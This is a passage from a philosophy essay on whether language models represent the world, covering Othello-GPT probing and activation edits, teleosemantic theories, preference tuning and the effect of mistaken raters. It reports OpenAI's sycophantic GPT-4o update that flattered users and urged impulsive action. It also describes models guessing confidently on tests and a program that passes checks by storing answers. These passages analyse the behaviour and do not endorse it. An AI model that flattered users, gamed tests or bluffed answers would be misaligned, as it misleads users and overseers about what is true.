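Researchers test whether the network uses the information by changing it. Suppose that after Black opens at C5, they alter the activations so that a probe reads D4 as white instead of black. On that board, White could play B6, C6, D6, E6 or F6, but no longer C4. No real game can reach this position. If the network now predicts those five moves, it was using the altered state. If it still predicts C4, C6 and E6, what the probe found does not affect the predictions.

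Li and colleagues ran this test on 1,000 positions that legal play can reach and 1,000 that it cannot. They had to alter several layers in turn, because later layers often restored the original disc from unaltered activations. If the altered board allowed N moves, they compared the network's top N predictions with those moves and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. Without the alteration, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors on the reachable boards and 2.59 on the unreachable ones. With it, they averaged 0.12 and 0.06. Each illegal move in the top N displaces a legal one and counts as two errors, so an average of 0.12 errors means about one wrong move in every 17 positions.

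Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by simple addition. They changed the activations x at each layer by the rule

x ← x + αd,

where d is the direction that the probe associates with "mine", "yours" or "empty" for a certain square, and α sets the size of the push. This cut the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10 when they changed a disc's owner, and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they removed a disc. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, repeated the linear probes and the edits with similar success. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, tested seven language models, including GPT-2 and LLaMA-2, and concluded that all of them learn the layout of the board as well as how to play.

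### A board worked out by local rules

The internal board does not explain everything the network does. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the thirtieth move, the right predictions often appear at an earlier layer than the complete board. Late in the game most empty squares are legal moves, so the network may be able to find legal moves by a shortcut. The probes also become less accurate towards the end. Even so, altering the internal board in the second half of the game changed the predictions as expected, with an average of 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without the alteration. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) concludes from such findings that the network has a model of the board but also relies on brittle heuristics.

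Interpretability researchers have traced some of these heuristics to single neurons. One neuron implements the rule that if a disc has just been placed on A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 belong to the opponent. The rule applies only to that part of the board, so other neurons must implement similar rules elsewhere. It fails when B4 or C4 belongs to the player about to move, though later layers tend to correct the error. On this evidence, Othello-GPT computes the board state using many local rules and has no general procedure for flipping trapped discs.

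If Othello-GPT follows local rules, it may not need a representation of the board. Yetman imagines Maha, who has to collect her children from school by a route she has never driven. She might use a map or take every right turn, and we could not tell which from her arrival alone. Researchers can distinguish the two possibilities in Othello-GPT because when they change its internal board state, the supposed map, the moves it predicts change too. Most of the rules they have traced help to produce this board state. The rules are untidy, but that concerns how the board state arises, and a frog's fly detector is fairly crude too. If a shortcut finds legal moves without using the board state, however, the board state contributes nothing to that success.

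The evidence is weaker for the network trained on championship games. If two openings lead to the same board, the same moves are legal after both. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) found that the championship network failed to group most such pairs together, while the one trained on random games did well. The championship network also failed immediately when the experimenters forced detours into its games. It had far fewer games to learn from, and it was learning to predict experts' moves. The position alone may not be the best guide to those moves, since two players who reach the same board by different openings may well differ in style.

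Some commentators have drawn larger conclusions from Othello-GPT. The AI researcher Andrew Ng took it as evidence that language models build world models, and linked this to a qualified claim about understanding. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) replies that the experiments establish that the network uses a representation within its own domain, and that calling this a world model does not give the network a wider capacity to understand.

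### Harding's three tests

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) proposed three tests for whether a pattern of activations represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property. The system must use that information to perform its task. And the pattern must be able, at least in principle, to misrepresent the property.

Othello-GPT clearly passes the test of information. If a square is equally likely to be mine, yours or empty, the uncertainty about its state is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. A probe that is right 99.6% of the time, with errors split evenly between the two wrong answers, reduces that uncertainty to about 0.04 bits.

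The edits show that the network uses the information. Harding adds a control: an edit to one property should leave probes for other properties working as before, because a single set of activations can carry information about several things. An edit to D4 that also scrambled its neighbours would usually produce wrong moves, so the low error counts suggest that most edits were fairly precise.

Misrepresentation is harder to establish. Yetman drops this test because accuracy and success do not always go together. A map of Toronto that shows the highways correctly and everything else wrongly will serve a driver who stays on the highways, but it still misrepresents the side streets. The example shows that an error need not cause a failure, but it gives no reason to count a state as a representation if that state can never be in error.

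The local rule for A4 seems to give a natural example of error, because the neuron marks B4 as the opponent's even when it belongs to the player about to move. But the neuron could instead represent only that a disc has just been placed on A4 and that B4 and C4 are occupied, which is true whenever it fires. The frog and the pellet raise the same problem. The later layers use the neuron's output as a sign of who owns the squares, so the output would be false on a theory like Millikan's but might be true on one like Neander's.

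Either way, something has to set the standard. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, notes that Harding is content to stipulate the system's task. If that were the only source of the standard, the network's errors would depend on the researcher's choice, as a thermometer's depend on its makers and users. Training offers a source that nobody has to stipulate. The weights that produce the board states grew and lasted because tracking the board improved the network's predictions. If training can give weights functions, tracking the board is a good candidate for the function of these weights, and they fail to perform it when they produce a state that misplaces a disc.

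### Whether the board is anything outside the text

A critic can accept all this and still deny that Othello-GPT represents anything beyond its text. The list of moves completely determines the board:

P(board | moves) = 1.

Li and colleagues point out that it is easy to write a program that computes the board position from the list of moves. Nobody played the 20 million random games on a physical board, so there were no discs for the network's states to represent. Perhaps the states represent only complicated features of the move lists.

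Coelho Mollo and Millière disagree, holding that the accuracy of these states depends on the actual state of the game and not merely on patterns in the text. No token names the owner of a square, and the network trained on random games treats different lists of moves alike when they lead to the same position. Its states therefore do not simply follow the wording, but leading to a certain position is still a feature of a list.

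Suppose the recorder at an Othello championship writes down the wrong square, and the move she writes happens to be legal. The players' board now differs from the board the record describes. A network that reads the record will compute the board the record describes, and training will compare its predictions with the rest of the record. The players' board affects this process only through what the recorder wrote.

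Othello-GPT's states seem best described as representing positions in the game, considered abstractly. Similarly, someone adding up a column of figures keeps a running total that is about a number, not ink, even though the figures on the page determine it. In this sense Othello-GPT does represent something other than tokens, but it does not show that a predictor can represent a fact that the text leaves open. Text leaves most facts open. For example, Australia's parliament would still be in Canberra even if every document said that Sydney was the capital.

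### The octopus and the telegraph

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning, because meaning connects words to something outside language. In their example, two English speakers stranded on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and begins to answer one of the speakers. It may send sensible replies about coconuts, but it has never encountered a coconut and cannot connect the signal with the fruit.

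Bender and Koller also expected the octopus to fail if asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière observe that language models often give plausible answers to such questions, so in their version of the story the islanders might never notice the substitution. This change doesn't affect the argument about meaning, which never depended on the octopus giving bad answers. Williams adds that Bender and Koller were writing about understanding, but that a version of their worry applies equally to internal representation.

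Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that the octopus is connected to coconuts through the people who send the messages. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, yet they can talk and think about it because of what others have told them. Text carries information about the world because people write much of it in response to the world. Williams is more cautious, because people often write about things that are absent, imaginary or long past. That weakens the correlation between the word "coconut" and nearby coconuts, but a state can carry information in Shea's sense without a strong correlation. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard this as the easy part of the problem. The hard part is to show that any state of the model has the *function* of carrying information about coconuts.

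### Prediction as a means to something else

The argument from pre-training distinguishes a language model's proximate function, which is to predict the next token, from its ultimate function, which is what it achieves by predicting the token, such as describing things accurately or solving a problem. The heart is roughly similar, in that it helps to keep an animal alive by pumping blood. If prediction works best when internal states track the world, training may favour states that do so, and tracking the world could become their function.

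The main reason to expect this is economy, since descriptions far outnumber the situations they describe. Suppose a collection of documents gives the capitals of 50 countries, each in 200 different phrasings. A model could memorise all 10,000 sentences, or it could store 50 pairs and 200 phrasings, 250 items in all. Coelho Mollo and Millière appeal to a mathematical equivalence between prediction and compression. If a model gives a token probability p, the token takes −log₂ p bits to encode, so better predictions mean shorter codes. They argue that the most efficient code for text about a structured domain follows the causes that produced the text, and they offer Othello-GPT as evidence that training can find such a code. They expect this to happen only in limited domains, since ordinary conversation has no fixed set of pieces and legal moves.

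The space-saving argument explains why a model should go beyond memorising sentences, but not whether what it stores is about the world or about words. A stored pair linking Poland to Warsaw saves the same amount of space whether it is about the country and the city or about their names.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also mention in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. Yetman describes an experiment by Patel and Pavlick, who gave a pre-trained model sixty pairs of colour codes and colour names and tested it on colours from another part of the spectrum. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time. This rose to 36% when the researchers systematically rotated the pairing of codes and names, but fell to 13% when they scrambled it at random. Coelho Mollo and Millière treat learning to map colour words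 to codes as a function that involves the world. But under the rotated pairing, the name that fits the actual colour counted as wrong. The examples in the prompt determined which answers were correct, and the states that produced the answers had no record of earlier success at that task.

### What pre-training corrects

Butlin argued earlier, in *Sharing Our Concepts with Machines*, that language models perform only linguistic tasks and so cannot represent the objects and properties that people use language to describe. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) accepts that a model can be connected to the world through other people's words, as we often are, but doubts that training to predict text could give it functions directed at particular things in the world.

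The loss function supports this doubt. Suppose that of all the documents that contain the words "The capital of Australia is", 70% continue with "Sydney" and 30% with "Canberra". If a model gives "Sydney" probability q and "Canberra" the rest, its average loss is

−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q).

The average loss is lowest, at about 0.61, when q is 0.7. A model that gave the true answer a probability of 0.99 would have an average loss of about 3.23, and training would lower that probability. Where most documents are accurate, training will favour true answers because they are common.

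Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and that, for a while, hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" is wrong if its task is to name the capital, but right if its task is to give the most probable next token. Williams argues that the second description fits a model that has only been pre-trained, because pre-training never checks whether a continuation is false.

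A defender can answer that the truth of what documents say helps explain the model's success. A state that links Poland to Warsaw improved the model's predictions because documents say that Warsaw is the capital, and they say so because it is. Selection favours whole chains of effects, as it did with the antelopes' haemoglobin, so the state's content could be the fact itself. The comparison with the frog suggests otherwise, because the frog's success depends on catching food, and pellets do not nourish it. That history gives a reason to look past the surface of what the frog detects. Pre-training gives no similar reason, since a base model succeeds by matching the documents even when they get the facts wrong.

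*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 conference paper, reaches a similar conclusion from within teleosemantics. It argues that the activations of pre-trained models represent co-occurrence statistics, meaning which words appear together, and that they can represent anything else only after further training. In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant draws on the philosophy of scientific models to reach a related view, that a language model represents a class of appropriate linguistic production constructed by its makers and does not directly represent the world.

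Representations of co-occurrence can still be wrong. If a base model's state has the function of matching how often "Sydney" follows certain words, it can match that frequency badly. Co-occurrence here covers more than a simple count of neighbouring words. Othello-GPT became good at predicting moves by computing a board that appears nowhere in the game records it was trained on, and a model of ordinary text may have to compute who is speaking, or what they have already said, to predict the next word.

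### When a matching structure gives content

Some researchers hope to reach the world by another route, through structure. A structural correspondence is a mapping that preserves relations, as a street map preserves which streets meet. If R is a relation between internal states and S a relation between things outside, a mapping f from the states to the things is a structural correspondence when

R(a, b) if and only if S(f(a), f(b))

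for all the states a and b concerned. Abdou and colleagues found a modest correspondence between the way some language models arrange colour words and the way people perceive the colours. Gurnee and Tegmark found directions in a model's activations that match the order of historical events and the locations of places.

Williams warns that such correspondences are far too common to give content by themselves. The distances between states of a frog's brain might happen to match the distances between asteroids in a distant galaxy. Following Shea, he also requires that later processing be sensitive to the internal relation and that the correspondence help explain why the system succeeds at its task.

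An experiment by Merullo and colleagues bears on sensitivity. They studied how language models answer a question about the capital of Poland after seeing that the capital of France is Paris. At certain layers, the model added a particular vector to its activations, and this changed the answer it was heading for from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the experimenters added the same vector while the model was processing China, it moved the answer towards "Beijing". The edit had no effect in 37% of cases, so this is not the whole mechanism. Williams suggests, somewhat speculatively, that the model may calculate the step from France to Paris and take the same step from Poland:

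Warsaw ≈ Poland + (Paris − France),

where each name stands for a vector of activations. If so, the relation between the vectors makes a difference to the output.

The vectors might still correspond either to the relation between countries and capitals or to the pattern in which their names appear together. Williams proposes testing which it is with countries such as Australia and Nigeria, whose names probably appear more often with "Sydney" or "Lagos" than with the names of their capitals. Researchers could adjust the activations to match the real capitals more closely, then adjust them to match the word pattern instead, and see which change improves performance more. For a base model, performing better means producing more probable continuations, whether or not they are true.

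This test could still show that a base model represents the real capitals. Williams imagines a model continuing a text in the style of someone who is bad at geography. It might start from the real capitals and then make its answer less accurate. The goal of predicting text allows such a mechanism, but it would be odd to infer from that goal alone that a model must have one, since a record of what well-informed people write would work equally well.

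An experiment by Chen and colleagues comes close to what Williams wants. They pushed the activations for city names away from those that a probe associated with the correct latitude and longitude, and the models got worse at naming each city's country. But they scored the answers by whether they were true, although neither model's training rewarded truth, and they did not test a rival structure based on words. The result shows that the models used something that matches geography, but not whether the match with geography, rather than with writing about geography, explains their success.

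### Errors that follow probable text

A system's mistakes can also be evidence of its function. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy and colleagues predicted that language models would do worse when the right answer is an unlikely piece of text, even in tasks where likelihood should not matter. One task was to decode a cipher that shifts each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4, a leading model in 2023, decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sequence of words, but 13% when it was an improbable one. A person who applied the rule letter by letter would have no reason to do better on the probable messages.

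GPT-4 had been through post-training, so these errors show that the influence of pre-training can persist through later training, not how a model trained only to predict behaves. In a follow-up, the same group tested o1, an early reasoning model that OpenAI had trained to work through a problem in many steps before answering. It did much better, especially on unusual versions of familiar tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word. But it was still more accurate on probable text than on improbable text, and needed fewer steps for it.

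The pattern of errors fits the view that training to predict gave these models' states the job of tracking text, but does not prove it, because a bias in how a system works need not reveal what the system is for. A pharmacist reading a doctor's bad handwriting relies on which drugs are common, and so sometimes misreads a rare one, but her job is to find out what the doctor wrote. Coelho Mollo and Millière similarly reply that sensitivity to patterns in text can be a means to an end that involves the world. Telling a means from an end requires asking which failures the training corrected. Pre-training corrects an improbable continuation even when it is true, so for a base model the patterns in text look more like the end than the means.

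## A chatbot trained to give accurate answers

Pre-training makes a true answer less likely whenever most documents give a false one, but post-training can make a false answer less likely because it is false, or at least because someone thinks it is. A chatbot is the language model most like a thermometer, because its developers adjust it until its outputs agree with some standard and want those outputs to be right about more than text. Coelho Mollo and Millière, in a paper finalized in February 2026, base their main argument for content in language models on post-training.

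### The argument from post-training

The argument has four premises. First, some states inside the model carry information about the world, because the people who wrote the training text were responding to the world. Second, further training strengthens some of these states and weakens others, depending on how they affect the model's answers. Third, when the training favours accurate answers, the states that last do so partly because of facts outside the text. For example, a state that links Australia to Canberra lasts because Canberra is the capital. Fourth, if a state lasts because it carries certain information, and the model uses it for that reason, then carrying that information is its function. It follows that the state represents the capital of Australia and can also misrepresent it.

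Coelho Mollo and Millière illustrate the third premise with a simplified example. They start with a model that answers questions reasonably well after pre-training and instruction tuning but has had no training specifically for accuracy. Judges then compare pairs of its answers and choose between them based only on which contains more truth and fewer falsehoods. Training on these choices makes more accurate answers more probable. The other usual aims of training, helpfulness and harmlessness, arguably depend on the world too, since advice on mending a tap helps only if it stops the leak.

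A chatbot that still often gets capitals wrong after training can have states with the function of tracking them, just as a beaver's splash means danger even if most splashes are false alarms.

*Large language models and linguistic intentionality* objects that fine-tuning is a fairly marginal procedure and not the reason today's models are so impressive, so it would be odd if it determined whether they have content. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that impressive performance and content are separate, since many simple animals have states with content. Dretske's rat supports their answer, since the rewards only gave an existing brain state control over the pressing. Post-training could similarly give a link between Australia and Canberra, built during pre-training, control over the chatbot's answer, which may need only a small change to the weights.

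### What preference tuning adjusts

The method in the example is direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, proposed as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback. Each item of training data consists of a prompt x, an answer a that a judge preferred, and an answer b that the judge rejected. Training adjusts the model to minimise the loss

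L = −E[ln σ(β ln(π(a | x)/π₀(a | x)) − β ln(π(b | x)/π₀(b | x)))].

Here π(a | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer a, and π₀(a | x) is the probability given by a frozen copy from before this stage. Each ratio measures how much more or less probable an answer has become. The expression inside σ is a margin, which is positive when the model has moved towards the preferred answer and away from the rejected one. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the margin into a number between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that a judge would prefer a to b. E is the average over all the pairs, and the minus sign makes the loss fall as the fit improves. A larger constant β keeps the model closer to the frozen copy, because a small change in the probabilities then produces a large margin.

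Suppose β is 0.5, the frozen copy gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.5 and "Canberra" 0.3, and a judge prefers "Canberra". At first the model is identical to its copy, so the margin is 0, σ is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. If training raises "Canberra" to 0.6 and lowers "Sydney" to 0.25, the ratios become 2 and 0.5. The margin is then about 0.69, σ is two thirds, and the loss has fallen to about 0.41. This pair's weight, 1 − σ, has dropped from a half to a third, because the method gives less weight to pairs that the model already ranks correctly.

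Rafailov and colleagues wanted to separate what a model has learned about people's opinions from what it asserts. If half of all people believe a misconception, they write, a model should be aware of it but should not state it as true half the time. The base model that gave "Sydney" a probability of 0.7, because 70% of documents named it, could not separate the two. Preference tuning can raise the probability of "Canberra" regardless of how many documents are wrong.

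However, the formula doesn't refer to Australia, so the facts can affect the loss only through the judges' choices. If nine in ten judges choose "Canberra", the loss is lowest when σ is 0.9, and the odds of "Canberra" against "Sydney" rise from 3:5 to about 49:1. If nine in ten wrongly choose "Sydney", the same formula favours "Sydney" by 135:1.

### When the raters are wrong

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, the conference paper on co-occurrence statistics, argues that fine-tuning redirects a model's representations towards human beliefs, as people express them in text and in their labels on the model's outputs. Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, reaches a similar conclusion by following the training signal. A rater compares an answer with what she believes and rates it, and the model receives only a number that makes similar answers more or less probable. Training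 therefore selects for text that satisfies raters.

Suppose raters mark answers to 1,000 questions and have correct beliefs about 950 of them. A state that tracks the facts leads to a rewarded answer 950 times, while one that tracks the raters' beliefs does so all 1,000 times. If training can produce either state, it will favour the one that tracks beliefs. On a selected-effects theory, that state should then have the function of tracking beliefs.

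The model earns as much reward for an answer that raters wrongly believe as for a true one. This counts against a defender's possible reply that the model responds to beliefs only as a means of responding to facts, as Neander said of the frog's response to light. The frog does not get a meal by responding to light from a pellet.

The calculation assumes that a model can learn which 50 questions the raters get wrong. It can if the mistakes are common misconceptions, because documents contain the same ones. The model can then do well on new questions by repeating what people generally believe. But if the 50 mistakes are lapses of memory with no pattern, the model can't predict from a new question whether the rater will get it wrong. A state that tracks the facts would still earn about 950 rewards in 1,000, and no state could reliably do better. The objection is therefore much stronger on subjects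 where raters share misconceptions than on those where they only make occasional memory errors.

Cojocariu also objects more generally that a chatbot has no needs of its own. Teleosemantics earned its credibility with creatures such as frogs, which go hungry when their own representations are wrong. A chatbot is connected to the world only through raters who have such needs. Requiring a system to have its own needs seems too strict, because selection through someone else's judgement can give a trait a function, as peahens' choices did for the peacock's tail. But the tail's function is to attract peahens, which suggests that a chatbot's function may be to satisfy raters rather than to give accurate answers.

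*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) adds that people can alter both the training text and the ratings as they like, so nothing in principle guarantees that a model's states will match the world. But a thermometer's maker can also put the marks anywhere, so the fact that people could break a connection does not show that it is missing.

A model that tracks beliefs would still be useful. With the raters above, it would give the true answer 950 times in 1,000. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that a system can deal competently with worldly matters even if its states are not directed at the world. The model's 50 false answers would come from misrepresentations if the states behind them were about capitals, but not if those states were about what people think the capitals are.

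### Thermometers set by a faulty reference

A factory sets its new thermometers against a reference thermometer that reads one degree high. In a bath at 37 °C the reference reads 38, so the workers mark 38 where each new column stops. An inspector then scraps any thermometer that differs from the reference by more than a tenth of a degree, which would include a correct one. The inspector keeps the rest because they agree with the reference, much as a chatbot's states survive training because raters approve of the answers they lead to.

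We would still say that every thermometer the factory sells misreports the temperature, because its makers meant it to show temperature and used the reference only to achieve that. Similarly, a chatbot's developers wanted accurate answers and hired raters to help get them. If the raters' mistakes teach the chatbot to answer "Sydney", it has failed to do what its developers wanted. A card telling nurses to subtract a degree would correct all the thermometers, but no single rule would correct the raters' errors, because they vary from question to question.

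Someone who grounds content in training history alone cannot use this answer, because it appeals to what the makers meant. The inspector's tests alone fit another description equally well, on which the thermometers are accurate and their mark for 38 stands for 37. Training alone likewise fits a description on which the chatbot's state correctly represents what raters believe, so its wrong answer about Australia does not come from a misrepresentation. Appealing to the developers' purposes makes the state a misrepresentation again, but only by making its content derived, like that of a thermometer reading.

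A defender of training history could instead include more of the history. Suppose hospitals send back thermometers that keep reading 38 for healthy patients, and the factory finds the fault in its reference and moves the marks. The positions of the marks on later thermometers then depend on the temperature and not just on agreement with the old reference. Developers can likewise correct labels and retrain a model when users discover mistakes. Some of these discoveries do not depend on a rater's opinion. For example, a tourist who goes to Sydney to see the federal parliament will find that it is not there, even if the raters believed it was.

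This reply works only where such corrections have been made, and many false answers never cause trouble for anyone. It also applies more to later models than to the first. Millikan's theory offers another reply, because it gives intentions functions of their own and could count the developers' intentions as part of the history. But the raters' marks alone do not make the facts the standard rather than the raters' beliefs.

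### Approval, guessing and accuracy

How far training rewards accuracy is partly an empirical question. One well-documented failure is sycophancy, a model's tendency to please its users at the expense of honesty. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April.

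The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Willison (2025) reproduces a passage in which the company wrote that several changes had each looked beneficial but might together have made the model more sycophantic. In an earlier statement, which a user posted on the company's forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

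This suggests that a chatbot's states might track what people like, as a third possibility besides the facts and what raters believe. People can give a thumbs-up to an answer because they like it, without having checked whether it is true. The model had become better at earning approval, but OpenAI treated the result as a fault and withdrew it. If content depends on the wider history of correction as well as on the reward signal, that decision also bears on what the states represent.

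Raters can also prefer falsehoods for their style. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) give the example of an annotator who prefers a confident sentence naming Sydney as Australia's capital to the single word "Canberra". They applied ordinary DPO to seven instruction-tuned models. The share of answers with noticeable factual errors rose in five of them, including Qwen2-7B, where it went from 18.2% to 23.8%. They then labelled every answer as factual or not and reversed the preference wherever a judge had chosen a false answer over a true one. They also made training favour the preferred answer more strongly in pairs with only one factual answer. With these changes, Qwen2-7B's error rate fell to 8.2%, and all seven models made fewer errors than after ordinary DPO.

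This is close to the example of judges who care only about truth, except that another language model, GPT-4o-mini, supplied the labels. GPT-4o-mini also scored the results, which is like checking thermometers against the reference the factory used to set them. TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, provided a more independent check. On one of its multiple-choice measures, the largest model's accuracy rose from 50% to 58.5%, so the new training did more than make the models agree with GPT-4o-mini.

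*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023) also ranked answers without human raters, using either their consistency with reference material or a model's own confidence. Training on the rankings made the model Llama-2 produce a higher percentage of correct claims on new topics. The confidence method uses no outside source, so it can improve accuracy only if the claims a model is more confident about are more often true. That connection must come largely from earlier training.

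*FLAME* (2024) reports that training a model only for accuracy can make it worse at following instructions. It also reports that training only for instruction-following can make a model less accurate, because such training encourages long, detailed answers. Developers who want a useful chatbot therefore have a reason not to train it exactly as Coelho Mollo and Millière's example describes.

Tests can also encourage false answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Most tests award one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model with a 30% chance of being right scores an average of 0.3 points by guessing and zero by declining to answer. Of ten popular tests the paper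 examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, so a model with probability p of being right can expect

p − 9(1 − p) = 10p − 9

points from answering. This is above zero only if p is more than 0.9.

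A guess scores only when it matches the answer key, so a state that makes these models' guesses more accurate will still last because of its relation to the facts, as far as the key is right. Guessing therefore doesn't show that the models' states are for something other than accuracy. The tests give no incentive for a state that tracks how likely an answer is to be right and stops the model from answering when the chance is low. A chatbot that confidently gives a false birthday may be misrepresenting the date while having nothing whose function is to stop it from answering. The tests affect training only indirectly, through developers who want their models to do well on them.

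### Answers that a program can check

Some training doesn't rely on anyone's opinion of whether an answer is right. A developer can ask a model to write a program that sorts numbers, run the program on twenty lists, and reward the model if every list comes out in order. If the program crashes, the model gets no reward, even if the program impresses experts. A developer can also train a model on proofs written in a formal language, using a checker that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. In both cases, a state that tracked what raters would say about an answer would do worse than one that tracked whether the program runs or the step follows.

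The rater-belief objection does not apply to this kind of training. But people still choose the tests, and a model can pass them without solving the intended problem. A program that stores the sorted versions of the twenty lists will pass without being able to sort anything else. The model's states might then have the function of getting programs through these tests rather than getting them to sort. Using random new lists on every run would largely solve this problem, because hardly any program could keep passing without sorting. A proof checker leaves less room for such tricks, but it cannot check whether people translated the original problem correctly into the formal language. If they did not, training rewards the model for a valid proof of something else.

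Programs can check answers in only some subjects. A computer can test a sorting program by running it, but it cannot test the claim that Canberra is a capital in this way. It can compare the claim with an answer key, but then a mistake in the key has the same effect as a rater's false belief. In four of the ten tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, language models do some or all of the grading and may accept a bluff. The objection therefore still applies to most of what people ask chatbots about.

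Combining several kinds of training could help. The same state might contribute to arithmetic answers that raters mark, programs that a computer runs and proofs that a checker accepts. If the raters shared a misconception about arithmetic, it would affect only their marks, so the state would do best overall by tracking the numbers. This resembles Dretske's requirement that an organism have more than one way of detecting the same condition. Combined training also gives a defender of training history the best reason to think that a chatbot's state is about something other than people's opinions. Coelho Mollo and Millière find a related kind of selection in recent robots. Developers train the models that control these robots on images, language and movements together, and some internal states last because they help the robot act successfully.

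### Looking for states that track truth

If training has produced internal states that track the truth, researchers should be able to find them. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein take seriously the hypothesis that language models represent whether sentences are true, because tracking truth is useful for many tasks. They propose four standards that an internal state should meet to count as a belief. The state should be accurate, usually marking true sentences as true. It should be coherent, so that if it marks "Canberra is the capital of Australia" as true, it marks the negation as false. It should be uniform, working the same way for chemistry as for geography. And the model should use it, so that changing the state changes what the model writes next.

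The standard of use excludes information that researchers can decode but the model does not use. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also mentions that a model may contain such information. Signals about a model's own reliability could be of this kind. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier findings that activations contain information about whether an answer is correct and how uncertain the model is. A model that gives a wrong birthday might therefore contain some sign that it is guessing, but not have been trained to use that sign when it answers.

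These standards do not settle whether a state tracks facts or beliefs. To measure accuracy, a researcher needs sentences that people have labelled as true or false. If the labels for 1,000 sentences contain the same 50 mistakes that the raters made, a state that tracks the raters' beliefs will get a perfect score, while one that tracks the facts will appear to be wrong 50 times. A better test uses questions that most raters got wrong and whose right answers are now known by other means. If the state matches the facts on these questions, and editing it changes the model's answers accordingly, the model is using information about the facts.

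A chatbot could also have both kinds of state. When a user insists that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the chatbot may agree because a state that tracks the user's opinion overrides another that tracks the capital. The answer alone would not reveal the state that tracks the capital, but removing the user's opinion from the prompt might.

Even a successful experiment would not explain error. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* traces this problem to accounts like Dretske's early one. If a state matches the facts on 47 of the 50 disputed questions, the other three count as errors only if there is reason to think the state is supposed to match the facts, and that reason has to come from the training or the developers' purposes.

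### Where the comparison with instruments fails

A thermometer shows one quantity, and because mercury expands regularly, its maker can set the whole scale from two points. A chatbot answers questions about almost anything, and no physical law connects its accuracy about capitals with its accuracy about medieval taxes. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore limit their claim to subjects where the training emphasised accuracy. A single state that met the standard of uniformity would help, because its function could be to track truth in general, including on new subjects, much as a bee's dance can indicate a place where no bee has been. If the model instead relies on a different state for each subject, training may never have corrected many of those states for accuracy.

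A thermometer also responds to the patient's current temperature. Cojocariu points out that the frog's cells stop firing when the fly goes away, whereas a chatbot's weights depend on flies, fires and cities only through text that people wrote earlier. He imagines settlers who take a chatbot to Mars. There, "outside" comes to mean a place where nobody can breathe, but the chatbot keeps suggesting that they step outside for fresh air until someone trains it on what the settlers have written. Cojocariu calls the chatbot a map of Earth carried to Mars and concludes that it isn't connected to anything around it.

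That comparison supports a different conclusion, since a map of Earth is still about Earth when someone takes it to Mars. The chatbot's advice is dangerous there because its information is about another place, not because it has no content. Some instruments also keep a record. Many mercury fever thermometers have a narrow part in the tube that stops the column from falling after the nurse takes the thermometer out, and the reading can still be right or wrong about what the patient's temperature was. A nurse can then shake the mercury down and take the patient's temperature again, but the chatbot has no way of measuring again. If it searches the web, it can find more recent reports, but only ones that somebody has written.

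The last difference is that a thermometer's maker knows that the column's position is the vehicle and why heat makes it rise, so a wrong reading has a short list of possible causes, such as a slipped scale or a cracked tube. A chatbot's developers choose the data and the loss, but training determines which activations affect the answer about Canberra, and the developers may never find out which ones do. For systems that combine a model with memory, search and other tools, Coelho Mollo and Millière think it is unclear whether the content belongs to the model, the temporary state of the whole system or a series of steps spread over time.

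They also suggest that the contents may not match any human concept. Training might, for example, produce a state that tracks what careful reference works tend to agree on. This state would usually fit both the facts and the raters' beliefs, and sometimes neither. No developer would have intended it, and researchers who tested only for facts and beliefs could easily mistake it for a state that tracks one or the other.

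## Duplicates and redeployed devices: past selection or present use

According to the argument from post-training, a chatbot's state is about the capital of Australia because training kept that state for its accuracy. An untrained chatbot could have exactly the same weights. It would answer every question the same way, but on this argument none of its states would be about anything. Philosophers have debated a human version of this case since the 1980s.

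### Swampman and the Swamp LLM

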